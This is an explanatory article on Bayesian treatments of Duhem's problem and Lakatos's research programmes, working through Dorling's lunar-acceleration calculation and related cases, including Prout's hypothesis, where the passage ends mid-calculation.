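# Bayesian reconstructions of the methodology of scientific research programmes

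## Duhem's problem, Lakatos's research programmes and degrees of belief

Bayesian reconstructions of the methodology of scientific research programmes are attempts to use probability theory to explain a habit of scientists that the philosopher Imre Lakatos described in the late 1960s. When a prediction fails, scientists usually change a supporting assumption rather than give up the central theory. Lakatos thought that this could be rational, and he wrote rules for doing it well. In 1979 Jon Dorling published a calculation meant to show that, under suitable conditions, the habit follows from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach adopted and popularized his approach.

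### Duhem's problem

Someone puts new batteries into an old torch and presses the switch. She expects light because she believes that the batteries are charged (T) and that the bulb is sound (A). The torch stays dark (E). At least one of these beliefs is false, but she cannot tell which from the darkness alone. T and A could each be true or false, which gives four possibilities, and E rules out only the one in which both are true. The bulb may be dead, the batteries may be flat, or both.

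In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory in physics can be tested only together with other assumptions. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, illustrates this with Newton's theory. The laws of motion and gravitation entail nothing about where a planet will appear in the sky, either alone or combined with the planet's earlier position. To predict that, an astronomer also needs the planet's mass, the number and masses of the other bodies in the solar system, and an account of how far the atmosphere bends light. Philosophers call these added assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, it follows logically that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, and Duhem's problem is how to decide which one to blame.

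Worrall points out that Duhem's argument does not rule out good observational grounds for rejecting a central theory. An astronomer would have such grounds if she had independent reasons to trust all her auxiliaries more than the theory. But those reasons would have to come from outside the deduction.

Newton, for one, did not hesitate to blame the auxiliary hypotheses. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos recounts Newton's visit in September 1694 to John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, some of whose data contradicted Newton's theory of the moon. Newton told Flamsteed to reinterpret the data and explained exactly how. He also taught him a better theory of atmospheric refraction, which Flamsteed used to correct his figures.

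### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos started from the work of Karl Popper, who had made refutation the mark of science. On Popper's account, a scientist proposes a bold theory, tries to refute it, and drops it when a well-tested result contradicts it. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, objected that every theory faces contrary results from the day it appears, so anyone who applied this rule strictly would have to throw out all of science at once. He proposed to appraise research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core and differ in their auxiliary hypotheses. The hard core consists of the claims that scientists in the programme keep when predictions fail. In Newton's programme, these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The scientists look for the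 fault in the auxiliary hypotheses, which form a protective belt around the core. Lakatos called a result that conflicts with the joint prediction of core and belt an anomaly.

The rule against directing a refutation at the core is the programme's negative heuristic. In his lectures Lakatos illustrated it with an invented planet that strays slightly from its Newtonian orbit. The Newtonian supposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on it, works out where that planet must be, and asks for a telescope big enough to find it. When nobody finds it, he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite detects no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. He never counts any of this against Newton's laws. Lakatos was not mocking the Newtonian, because each supposition added a new testable prediction, and he thought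 that if one of them was eventually confirmed, nobody would doubt that this was an outstanding success.

A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. That model violated his own third law, so he had the sun and planet revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them and the sun a size, and went on to consider spinning balls and the planets' pull on each other. Lakatos stresses that no awkward observation prompted the early steps. Newton could ignore most of the data that contradicted his first models because he knew they were false and knew roughly what would replace them.

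So far this would allow any amount of stubbornness. Lakatos guards against that by distinguishing progressive from degenerating change. A programme progresses theoretically if each new version predicts some fact that its predecessor did not, and empirically if at least some of those predictions turn out true. It degenerates if its members only adjust the protective belt to fit known facts, or if their new predictions keep failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives his favourite contrast. Edmond Halley observed part of a comet's path, used Newtonian mechanics to calculate the rest, and correctly predicted its return. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and when it came in Russia they explained it afterwards.

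Lakatos requires every step in a research programme to add content, but only requires some of the new content to prove correct "every now and then". He says openly that this leaves room for dogmatic adherence to a programme through a long run of apparent refutations, but he does not say how long that run may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* notes that he supplies no way to measure degeneration and no point at which it becomes fatal.

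This amounts to a slow answer to Duhem's problem. Lakatos advises scientists who face an inconsistent set of theories to try replacing first one member, then another, then perhaps both, and to keep whichever new combination most increases confirmed content. They learn where the fault lay by seeing which replacement succeeds, which sometimes takes decades.

### What a methodological decision leaves out

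Lakatos says that the hard core is irrefutable by the "methodological decision" of the programme's proponents, though they may have to abandon it once the programme stops anticipating new facts. This decision concerns how scientists should act, not how confident they should be that the core is true after an anomaly. A scientist could follow the rule fully while thinking the core false.

To some extent Lakatos left this out on purpose. In an essay on Copernicus written with Elie Zahar in 1972–3, he asked readers to forget about beliefs and states of mind for the time being and consider only statements and their content. Yet he saw that his appraisals needed some connection with truth. Popper wanted no principle of induction, but Lakatos argued for a modest one, the conjecture that the methodology of research programmes is better suited than any other to approaching the truth in our actual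 universe. Without it, he wrote, "progress" and "degeneration" would be "mere honorific titles awarded in a pure game". He conceded that the principle was thin, ad hoc and impossible to refute. Because it concerns only whole methodologies, an astronomer could accept it and still not know how far an anomaly in the moon's motion should lower her confidence in the law of gravitation.

The Bayesians claim to fill this gap. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, holds that probability theory rationally constrains how scientists change their beliefs. He considers these constraints particularly interesting when hypotheses can only be tested together, and says they can be used to compute how the credibility of each hypothesis must change. If he is right, the Bayesians have, in the words of Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem* (2018), "an explanation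 and a justification for Lakatos".

Lakatos himself thought it hopeless to appraise theories by their probability. In a 1968 paper he credited Popper with having shown that all theories are equally improbable, which would mean that probability cannot rank them. In another essay that year he criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct an inductive logic, in which evidence would support a theory to a definite, objective degree, as a degenerating programme in philosophy. His central charge, which Hartmann (2024) quotes in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, was that Carnap had set out to find the rational degree of belief in scientific theories, had retreated to the rational degree of belief in particular sentences, and had finished with the mere consistency of a person's beliefs with one another.

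Lakatos is even blunter in his essay on Copernicus. He knew of several unpublished attempts to show that Copernicus's theory was more probable than Ptolemy's on sixteenth-century evidence, and reported that all had failed. He had heard that Dorling was working on a new one and wrote, "He will not succeed", offering no argument at that point beyond the earlier failures. His general verdict, which Hartmann also quotes, was that probabilism as a theory of knowledge had been "degenerating for a long time".

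Howson and Urbach were students of Lakatos. According to Gonzalez in *El razonamiento científico desde una perspectiva bayesiana*, they set out in their 1989 book, *Scientific Reasoning: The Bayesian Approach*, to do away with the tradition of Popper and Lakatos, and with that of the statisticians Fisher, Neyman and Pearson. Lakatos died in 1974, before Dorling published his solution to Duhem's problem. Hartmann, himself a Bayesian, doubts that the solution would have impressed Lakatos.

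### Credences and how to revise them

Howson and Urbach's kind of Bayesian starts from consistency, which Lakatos thought a poor end for Carnap's programme. Worrall explains why Carnap's successors gave up on objective degrees of support. Suppose an urn holds 50 balls, each black or white, in an unknown proportion, and nobody has drawn a ball yet. If all 51 possible proportions are equally likely, the probability that exactly half the balls are white is 1 in 51, or about 0.02. If each ball is independently as likely to be white as black, the probability is about 0.11. Both assumptions treat the possibilities evenly, and it is hard to argue that either is correct.

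Bayesians start from a person's credence, her degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). They require her credences at any one time to obey the rules of probability, so that, for instance, her credences in T and in the negation of T add up to 1. The usual argument for this is that someone whose credences broke the rules would accept as fair a set of bets on which she was bound to lose money. Bayesians also require her to revise her credences by conditionalisation. When she learns E, and nothing else relevant, her new credence in T must equal her previous credence in T on the supposition that E is true. Her credence before the evidence is her prior, and her credence after it is her posterior.

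Bayes's theorem gives the posterior. With P for credence and a vertical bar for "on the supposition that", it reads:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

P(E | T) is the likelihood of T, the probability of the evidence on the supposition that T is true. The denominator is the probability of the evidence overall, which comes from adding up the two ways in which E could happen:

P(E) = P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not-T) × P(not-T)

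In the torch example, suppose the owner was 80 per cent confident that the new batteries were charged, so P(T) = 0.8. The bulb was old, and she gave it a one-in-four chance of being dead, whatever the state of the batteries. If the batteries are charged, the torch stays dark only if the bulb is dead, so P(E | T) = 0.25. If they are flat, it is bound to stay dark, so P(E | not-T) = 1. The probability of a dark torch is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, and her confidence in the batteries falls to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which leaves her undecided.

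The same sum is shorter in odds. The odds on T are the probability that T is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Write out Bayes's theorem once for T and once for not-T, divide the first equation by the second, and P(E) cancels:

posterior odds on T = prior odds on T × P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)

For the batteries, this gives odds of 4 × 0.25 / 1 = 1, or 1 to 1. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the credence is 0.5, as before.

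If the bulb were instead nearly new, with only a one-in-twenty chance of being dead, and her opinion of the batteries were unchanged, the odds on the batteries would fall from 4:1 to 0.2:1 (4 × 0.05 = 0.2), a credence of about 0.17. The dark torch now lowers her credence in T much further because she trusted A more. How much the failure counts against each hypothesis depends on her prior credence in both, and Dorling used this feature of the theorem.

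The torch is an easy case in one respect. If the batteries are not charged they are flat, and everyone knows what flat batteries do. The negation of a scientific theory is a much vaguer thing. "Newton's law of gravitation is false" covers every rival to the law, including rivals that nobody has thought of, and for this reason philosophers call it the catch-all. Its likelihood is an average of the likelihoods of all these rivals, each weighted by how probable that rival would be if T were false:

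P(E | not-T) = P(E | T₁) × P(T₁ | not-T) + P(E | T₂) × P(T₂ | not-T) + …

where T₁, T₂ and so on are the rivals, taken so that no two can be true together and so that they exhaust the alternatives. Nobody can write this list out in full. Hartmann calls it unsatisfactory to treat a future theory as already hidden in the catch-all, because nothing is known about such a theory and nobody has assigned it a prior. The odds form nevertheless needs a value for P(E | not-T), or at least a limit on how large it could be, and Dorling had to supply one when he took up an anomaly in the motion of the moon.

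## Dorling on why a failed prediction can leave the core theory almost untouched

### The moon's secular acceleration

Ancient records of eclipses imply that the moon has been gaining speed. Astronomers call this the moon's secular acceleration, where "secular" means that the change builds up over centuries rather than oscillating. By the late eighteenth century, they had estimated that it put the moon ahead of where a constant speed would have taken it by about 10 arcseconds times the square of the number of centuries elapsed (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Over twenty centuries, this comes to a little more than one degree, about twice the apparent width of the moon.

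In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the effect from Newton's theory. The pull of the other planets is slowly making the Earth's orbit rounder, which changes the sun's influence on the moon and speeds the moon up slightly. His calculation gave the observed figure. Astronomers took this as a triumph for the theory, and for more than sixty years nobody found fault with his calculation.

The agreement arose because Laplace had mistakenly dropped some terms. When John Couch Adams restored them in 1853, the predicted acceleration fell from about 10 arcseconds to about 6. Adams begins *On the Secular Variation of the Mean Motion* by remarking how easy it is, in a long approximation, to neglect something that seems insignificant but later proves to matter a great deal.

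Astronomers blamed an assumption about the Earth rather than Newton's theory. They timed the moon by the Earth's rotation, which they had to assume was steady. But the tides drag on the Earth as it turns. If this friction slows the rotation noticeably, the days grow longer, the moon covers more of its orbit in each day, and it appears to speed up. Later measurements confirmed that tidal friction slows the Earth, but nobody had measured it in the 1850s.

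Dorling regards the episode as an almost perfect controlled experiment, because the theory and the observations stayed the same and only a correction to the mathematics turned a success into a failure. Astronomers had counted the success as strong evidence for Newton's theory but treated the failure as a minor embarrassment. Dorling asks whether a rational person could react so unevenly.

### The calculation of 1979

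In Dorling's 1979 paper, T is the part of Newtonian theory that Laplace and Adams used. A is the hypothesis that tidal friction is too weak to appreciably affect the moon's apparent motion. E is the observed acceleration, which conflicts with what T and A jointly predict once Adams's correction to the calculation is included.

Dorling gave T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6. These were his guesses at how an astronomer of the time would have bet before learning how the prediction compared with the observations. He also assumed that T and A were independent, so learning whether one was true would not, by itself, change the astronomer's credence in the other.

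As with the torch, there are four combinations to consider, and Dorling needed the probability of E under each:

- If T and A are both true, E cannot happen, so its probability is 0.
- If T is true and A is false, some poorly understood influence on the Earth's rotation is adding to the effect. Dorling put the chance that the total would have the right sign and come within 10 per cent of the observed value at 1/20.
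- If T and A are both false, the same unknown influence is at work. It blurs any difference between Newton's prediction and a rival's, so the probability is again 1/20.
- If T is false and A is true, a rival to Newton's theory has to produce the acceleration without help. Dorling estimated that only 1/50 of an astronomer's credence in the rivals went to theories that would give an effect of this kind. Such a theory would still have only a 1/20 chance of giving the right figure, so the probability is 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000.

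The 1/50 is the quantity r, the probability of E if T is false and A true, as a fraction of its probability if A is false. Dorling also uses it to handle the catch-all, and he defends it from the physics of the period. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory had equations that, like Newton's, work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and such equations should not produce a long-term acceleration. Some theories in which gravity takes time to travel do produce one, but Laplace had shown, for an attractive class of them, that the effect would be vastly too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling thought 1/50 was, if anything, generous to the rivals. He based it on an estimate of how an astronomer would have spread her credence over them, with some set aside for theories nobody had yet invented, rather than on a count of theories.

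Each prior in the table is the product of the separate priors, so the prior for T and A together is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Each posterior is the row's entry in the fourth column divided by that column's total.

| Combination | Prior | Probability of E | Prior × probability of E | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01800 | 0.897 |
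| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00200 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.02006 | 1 |

The astronomer's credence in Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.897. Her credence that tidal friction is negligible falls from 0.6 to about 0.003.

T loses little because E counts almost as heavily against its rivals. E rules out T with A, the combination to which she gave more than half her credence, but it also comes close to ruling out the third row, not-T with A. If tidal friction is negligible, Newton's theory cannot account for the acceleration, and the rivals almost certainly cannot either. Before the evidence, 60 per cent of T's probability lay in its combination with A, and the same was true of not-T. T loses all of that share and not-T nearly all of it, so T stays almost nine times as probable as its negation.

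If Laplace had been right, T and A together would have predicted the observed acceleration. The 0 in the top row of the table would then be a 1, and the fourth column would sum to 0.56006. The rows where T is true would sum to 0.558 and the rows where A is true to 0.54006, giving posteriors of 0.996 for T and 0.964 for A. These match the figures that Critical Rationalism reports from the 1979 paper.

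The success would have cut the astronomer's credence that Newton's theory was false from 0.1 to about 0.004, while the failure raised it from 0.1 only to 0.103. The success would have multiplied her odds on the theory by about 30, while the failure divided them by 1.03. Dorling concluded that a theory could survive a long run of such failures if it had an occasional success.

### The formulas of 1982

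When Dorling rewrote the calculation in odds in 1982, he found that two assumptions he had thought important were unnecessary. The result does not depend on the precision of astronomical predictions or on T starting out much more probable than A.

They rest on two assumptions besides the fact that T and A together exclude E. T and A must be independent, and once A is false, E must be equally probable whether T is true or not. Call that probability q, which was 1/20 in the lunar case. If T is true, E can happen only when A is false, so:

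P(E | T) = q × P(not-A)

If T is false, E can happen either way, though with the smaller probability r × q when A is true:

P(E | not-T) = r × q × P(A) + q × P(not-A)

The new odds on T are the old odds multiplied by the first of these and divided by the second. Every term contains q, so it cancels. Dividing top and bottom by P(not-A) then leaves:

new odds(T) = odds(T) / (1 + r × odds(A))

The same steps work for A. If A is true, E can happen only when T is false, so P(E | A) = r × q × P(not-T). If A is false, the probability of E is simply q. Again q cancels:

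new odds(A) = r × P(not-T) × odds(A)

With the lunar figures, the odds on T fall from 9 to 9 / (1 + 0.02 × 1.5) = 8.74, a credence of 0.897. The odds on A fall from 1.5 to 0.02 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.003.

Since q has dropped out, the precision of a prediction makes no difference when it fails. Dorling could have replaced 1/20 with 1/2, as if the theory had predicted only the sign and rough size of the effect, and the probability of T would still have fallen to 0.897. Precision matters when a prediction succeeds, because T and A together then give E a probability of 1 instead of q. If Laplace had been right with a prediction that vague, the probability of T would have risen to 0.972 instead of 0.996. Successful predictions therefore raise the probability of a theory more in the exact sciences than in the inexact ones, but in a case like the moon's, the precision of a failed prediction does not lower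 that probability any further.

The priors matter less than one would expect. Suppose an astronomer is doubtful about Newton's theory (P(T) = 0.6) and fairly sure that tidal friction is negligible (P(A) = 0.9). By the formulas, the failed prediction changes the odds on T from 1.5 to 1.5 / (1 + 0.02 × 9) = 1.27, and those on A from 9 to 0.02 × 0.4 × 9 = 0.072. Her credence in T falls only from 0.6 to 0.56, while her credence in A falls from 0.9 to 0.067, even though common sense suggests that she should blame T. Dorling suspected that this would surprise most philosophers. He also thought that some astronomers of the period really did start from roughly these opinions.

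T is not quite so safe if A starts close to certainty. With P(T) at 0.9 and P(A) at 0.99, T falls to 0.75 and A to 0.165. A still loses much more probability than T, but Dorling warns that the probability scale is misleading here. The odds on T have dropped from 9 to about 3, a loss of two-thirds. A theory that starts with a high probability can lose a great deal of support before its probability looks low, so he prefers to judge a refutation by the change in the odds.

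Dorling concludes that "the most probable of them will in general suffer least" is a mistaken rule for hypotheses that fail together. Newton's theory was protected by the 1/50, the small share of credence that went to rivals able to explain the acceleration without giving up A. The formula for T partly supports him. The odds on T shrink by a factor of 1 + r × odds(A), which stays close to 1 as long as r is small and A is not close to certain. The prior of T does not appear in that factor. But r is itself somebody's degree of belief. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls the exercise a homework problem, because Dorling had to find numbers that would yield a verdict astronomers had already reached.

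### Cases in which the core is not protected

Scientists sometimes set up a crucial experiment, one in which a theory and its main rival predict different results. If the result is the one that the rival predicts, r is close to 1. Since 1 + odds(A) equals 1 / P(not-A), the formulas then reduce to:

new odds(T) = P(not-A) × odds(T)

new odds(A) = P(not-T) × odds(A)

The torch was a case of this kind, because flat batteries guarantee that it won't light even if the bulb works. The first formula gives the same even odds as before that the batteries are flat.

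The table sets the crucial experiment beside the lunar case, with the same two pairs of priors.

| Prior of T | Prior of A | r | New credence in T | New credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

When r is 1, the hypothesis that started out more probable comes off better, which is the rule that Dorling rejected for the general case. Swapping the priors therefore shifts the blame to the other hypothesis. Critical Rationalism objects that this makes the Bayesian scheme least helpful when scientists most need it, in a contest between major theories such as Newton's and Einstein's. The calculation still gives an answer there, but two scientists who trusted different hypotheses beforehand will get different answers from the same experiment. To settle this, they have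 to test A separately. If they become nearly certain of A, then P(not-A) is close to 0 and T cannot survive.

In a passage that Critical Rationalism quotes from the 1979 paper, Dorling says that he wants to attack the "cavalier attitude" of Lakatos and others to refutations. He thought this attitude was justified only under stringent conditions: T had to be substantially more probable than not, and no plausible rival could readily explain the anomaly. By his own later formula, the first condition doesn't affect how far the odds on T fall, only whether T is still more likely true than false afterwards.

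Dorling thought that the physical sciences often meet the condition about rivals and that the social sciences usually do not. His first example is Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, when in fact they rose. A Marxist could reply that the workers had gained unexpected power, or that capitalists had read Marx and changed their behaviour. But to predict a revolution at all, Marx had to regard such things as very unlikely, so his P(A) was close to 1. On Dorling's reading, nearly every rival to Marxism also led people to expect living standards to rise, which makes r close to 1 as well. Dorling gives no figures, but if P(T) were 0.9, P(A) 0.99 and r 1, the odds on T would fall from 9 to 0.09, a credence of about 0.08. With the same priors and an r of 1/50, T would keep a credence of 0.75.

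His other example is Freud. In Dorling's telling, Freud inferred from a patient's dream about white wolves that the patient, as a small child, had seen his parents having sex in a particular position. The parents denied ever using it. Freud could answer that they had repressed the memory, giving up the auxiliary hypothesis that they were reporting the facts correctly. But if Freud's theory is false and the parents are honest, we would expect them to deny it, so r is again close to 1.

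The assumption that T and A are independent is also harder to defend in this case, because repression is part of Freud's own theory. Someone who believes the theory will think repression more likely than someone who does not. Dorling admits this in a note. He suggests defining A by circumstances that anyone could check without accepting Freud, such as the family's sleeping arrangements and how openly the parents discussed sex. He adds that the calculation could be done without assuming independence, though the formulas would be messier.

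Marx and Freud are weak evidence for a verdict on the social sciences as a whole, and Dorling picked two theories that he plainly disliked. His formulas apply to physics and sociology in the same way. In either subject, a failed prediction does much more damage to a theory's core when rival theories predict the anomaly, as they did for Marx but not for Newton.

### Failed predictions that support the core

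Both formulas assume that, once A is false, T is no better and no worse than its rivals at accounting for E. Sometimes it is much better. Dropping that assumption gives a more general formula:

new odds(T) = odds(T) × P(E | T and not-A) / [P(E | not-T and not-A) + P(E | not-T and A) × odds(A)]

If this fraction is greater than 1, the odds on T go up, even though the prediction from T and A has failed. Dorling credits the point to Hal Caswell, of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who wrote to him that this had happened with some results in evolutionary biology.

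The most common example is a prediction that gets the kind of effect right but its size wrong. Suppose a theory predicts an effect that nobody else expects, and the effect appears but is a third smaller than predicted. If some overlooked disturbance could easily account for the difference, the result counts against the rivals more than against the theory. Dorling is willing to apply the same reasoning to Marx. If a theorist correctly predicts an unlikely revolution and gets only the date wrong, his theory should gain support.

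Dorling's strangest example is an experiment by Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas. They were testing the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. If it does, a freely hanging iron rod should twist slightly when magnetized, because the circulating charges have angular momentum. In Dorling's account, the rod twisted as expected, but the result was wrong by a factor of 2. The calculation was too simple to hide a mistake, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would produce the discrepancy. Physicists attributed it to some unknown cause and accepted the theory anyway. Relativistic quantum mechanics later accounted for the missing factor.

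Here A is the hypothesis that no mysterious cause was at work. Dorling puts the odds on A at 1,000 or more, so by ordinary standards the physicists should have trusted A rather than blamed it. He replies that without circulating currents there was almost no reason for the rod to twist in this way, whether or not a mysterious cause was present. Suppose the probability of the result was 1 in 10,000 if the theory was false, and close to 1 if the theory was true and a mysterious cause was at work. With odds of 1,000 on A, the denominator is 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 0.1, and the odds on the theory rise tenfold.

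The example is more sensitive to its numbers than Dorling suggests. If the probability of the result on the rival theories had been 1 in 1,000, the denominator would have been about 1 and the experiment would have left the theory's probability roughly unchanged. Dorling does say that the figure was considerably smaller, but the whole effect depends on it. He is also generous in treating the result as close to certain on the theory plus a mysterious cause, since such a cause might have altered the twist by any factor. The argument works best if E means only that the rod twisted in the right way and by roughly the right amount.

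A scientist still cannot design an experiment that would support her theory whatever happened. Before the experiment, her prior must equal the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is. If some results would raise her credence, others must lower it. Seeing no twist at all would have made Einstein and de Haas's theory less probable. Learning only that the prediction had failed, without learning how, would also have counted slightly against it.

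Dorling also finds the reverse effect, in which a correct prediction counts against the theory behind it. General relativity implies that Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had reported a figure of 42 to 43. Robert Dicke's rival theory predicted about 5 arcseconds less. He pointed out that astronomers had always revised such figures, and he had reasons to think that the next revision would move this one towards his prediction. If he was right that the reported figure was probably inaccurate, its close match with general relativity was a coincidence that counted mildly in favour of his theory. Dorling accepts this reasoning, although other measurements later discredited Dicke's theory. The effect occurs only if A, the assumption that the astronomers' figure is accurate, is less probable than not. This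 is uncommon, because scientists seldom base a prediction on an assumption they disbelieve.

### Two experiments that disagree

Sometimes two versions of the same test give opposite results. Dorling's simpler example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. They used two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil. The slightly larger one gave Newton's value and the other gave Einstein's. This ruled out the hypothesis that both instruments had worked properly, so the only question left was which theory made the pair of results more probable, given that at least one instrument had failed.

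The astronomers argued that the heat could have distorted the larger telescope's mirror, which would have shifted the star images from Einstein's positions towards Newton's. They could think of no fault that would have shifted the other telescope's images the opposite way. The conflicting results were therefore far more probable if Einstein was right. According to Dorling, the astronomers had no direct evidence at the time that the mirror had distorted.

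Dorling works through a second example numerically. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that quantum mechanics conflicts with every local hidden-variable theory. In such a theory, particles carry properties that settle the outcomes of measurements in advance, and a measurement on one particle has no instant effect on another far away. Experimenters can test the conflicting predictions with pairs of photons from a single atom. They send each photon to a polarizer, a filter that lets through light vibrating in one direction, and count how often both photons get through at various angles between the polarizers. At some angles, quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations than any local hidden-variable theory allows.

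In Dorling's account, Richard Holt did the experiment first and did not find the quantum correlations, and John Clauser then found them with a less trusted apparatus. Let T be quantum mechanics, not-T the local hidden-variable theories, and A the hypothesis that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough to show the correlations if they existed. Dorling supposes that both men slightly preferred hidden variables, with P(T) = 0.45, and trusted Holt's apparatus, with P(A) = 0.8.

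Hidden-variable theories predict Holt's result, and so does a faulty apparatus under either theory. That makes r equal to 1, so the formulas for a crucial experiment apply:

new odds(T) = 0.2 × 0.45/0.55 = 0.164, a credence of 0.14

new odds(A) = 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, a credence of 0.69

Holt got the result he is supposed to have expected, but his confidence in his apparatus fell from 0.8 to 0.69, because an insensitive apparatus would have given the same result. Dorling suggests that Holt did not publish because he still saw a more than 30 per cent chance that his equipment was at fault.

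Dorling gives Clauser's apparatus only an even chance of working properly. He also supposes that Clauser's first results were tentative, with a 1 per cent probability that chance alone would produce such correlations. If quantum mechanics is true, the probability of those results is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. If quantum mechanics is false, the probability is 0.01. The odds on quantum mechanics therefore rise by a factor of 50.5, from 0.164 to 8.26, which gives a credence of 0.89. Confidence in Clauser's apparatus rises from 0.5 to 0.94, and confidence in Holt's falls to about 0.09 (Dorling prints 7 per cent, but his formula gives 8.6 per cent).

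Clauser's preliminary positive result outweighs Holt's negative one, even though Clauser's apparatus was less trusted. Noise easily hides a correlation but seldom creates one, so Clauser's result was much harder to explain away than Holt's.

The actual history was different. AIP's *Entanglement and experiment, part 2* (2026), based largely on interviews with Clauser and his collaborator Abner Shimony, puts Clauser first. By 1972, he and Stuart Freedman had results that agreed with quantum mechanics. This disappointed Clauser, as Dorling's assumption about his preferences would suggest. Holt's contrary result came later, and physicists presumed something had gone wrong with it.

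The order of the two results makes no difference to the final odds on quantum mechanics. On Dorling's figures, with his numbers for Clauser's apparatus standing in for the 1972 experiment, that experiment first raises the odds from 0.82 to 41. Holt's result then cuts them to a fifth, or 8.26, the same as in the other order. But the order does change the explanation of why Holt did not publish. By the time he had his result, hidden variables would have had a credence of only about 0.02, and his confidence in his apparatus would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.09, giving him a much stronger reason to hold back than the one Dorling suggests.

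Dorling also says that Clauser got Holt's result when he used Holt's apparatus, but Clauser (1976) reports otherwise in *Experimental Investigation of a Polarization Correlation Anomaly*. He built an apparatus much like the one that Holt and Francis Pipkin had used at Harvard, with the same sequence of light emissions from mercury atoms and the same method of exciting them, but a different type of polarizer. He ran it for 412 hours and measured a correlation quantity that must be zero or less if any local hidden-variable theory is true. He obtained 0.0385 ± 0.0093, where quantum mechanics predicted 0.0348. Holt and Pipkin had obtained −0.034 ± 0.013, where quantum mechanics predicted 0.016 for their equipment.

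So the choice of atom and the way of exciting it did not explain the Harvard result. Clauser looked for other faults in the experiment and found none that, in his opinion, totally invalidated it. He most suspected the lamp, because its glass was under stress and stressed glass alters the polarization of light passing through it. Holt and Pipkin had tried to correct for this, but Clauser thought they had measured the wrong quantity and relied on an assumption to infer the right one.

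## Howson and Urbach on Prout's hypothesis and what Lakatos left unanswered

In *Scientific reasoning*, a textbook first published in 1989, Howson and Urbach (2005) applied Dorling's method to William Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights, which Lakatos had also used as an example of a theory that survives apparent refutation. Prout's hypothesis had a much weaker record than Newton's theory, which had more than a century and a half of successes by the time Adams corrected Laplace's calculation.

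### Prout's hypothesis

In 1815 Prout, an English doctor with a strong interest in chemistry, published an anonymous paper on the weights of atoms. Nobody could weigh an atom, so chemists inferred the relative weights of atoms from the densities of gases and the quantities in which substances combine. Taking hydrogen as 1, Prout put nitrogen at 14, chlorine at 36 and iodine at 124, and all the other elements he listed also had whole-number weights. A year later he suggested that this was because hydrogen might be the basic matter that makes up every other element.

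Prout arrived at 36 for chlorine by adjusting a measurement. In his paper, which *Elements and Atoms* reprints with notes, he started from other chemists' figure for the density of hydrogen chloride gas, 1.278 times that of air. He supposed that this was too low in the same proportion as the measured densities of oxygen and nitrogen, and raised it to 1.2845. The gas forms from equal volumes of hydrogen and chlorine with no change in total volume, so its density is the average of theirs. With hydrogen at 0.0694, chlorine comes to 2 × 1.2845 − 0.0694, or about 2.5, which is 36 times the density of hydrogen. The original figure would have given (2 × 1.278 − 0.0694) / 0.0694 = 35.83, which is also the measured value that Howson and Urbach treat as the anomaly.

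Boron fitted worse. On a scale that sets hydrogen at 0.125, its measured weight was 0.829, and the nearest multiple of hydrogen's weight is 0.875. With hydrogen as 1, that is 6.63 instead of 7. Critical Rationalism says that Prout and Thomas Thomson, the chemist who edited the journal, wanted to adjust such figures to fit the theory and put the differences down to experimental error.

They had some grounds for suspicion. Hydrogen is so light that 25 litres of it weigh only about two grams, so a small error in weighing the container could ruin the result. Prout also believed that gases still held water after the most careful drying, and he said his theory would show exactly how much. He was using T to correct the data, as Newton had done with Flamsteed. Even a careful analysis left a lot of room for error. According to the notes in *Elements and Atoms*, an error of 1 per cent in one of Prout's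 measurements would have moved potassium from 40 times the weight of hydrogen to 39 or 41.

### The calculation

Here T is the hypothesis that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. A is the hypothesis that the samples were pure enough and the methods accurate enough to give chlorine's true weight. E is the measured value of 35.83.

Howson and Urbach judged that chemists such as Prout and Thomson were fairly certain of T, and thought A more likely true than false without being sure of it. They turned this into priors of 0.9 and 0.6, the same as Dorling's, and again the sum treats T and A as independent. The following likelihoods yield their results:

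- If T and A are both true, chlorine weighs 36 and the chemists measure it correctly, so the probability of E is 0.
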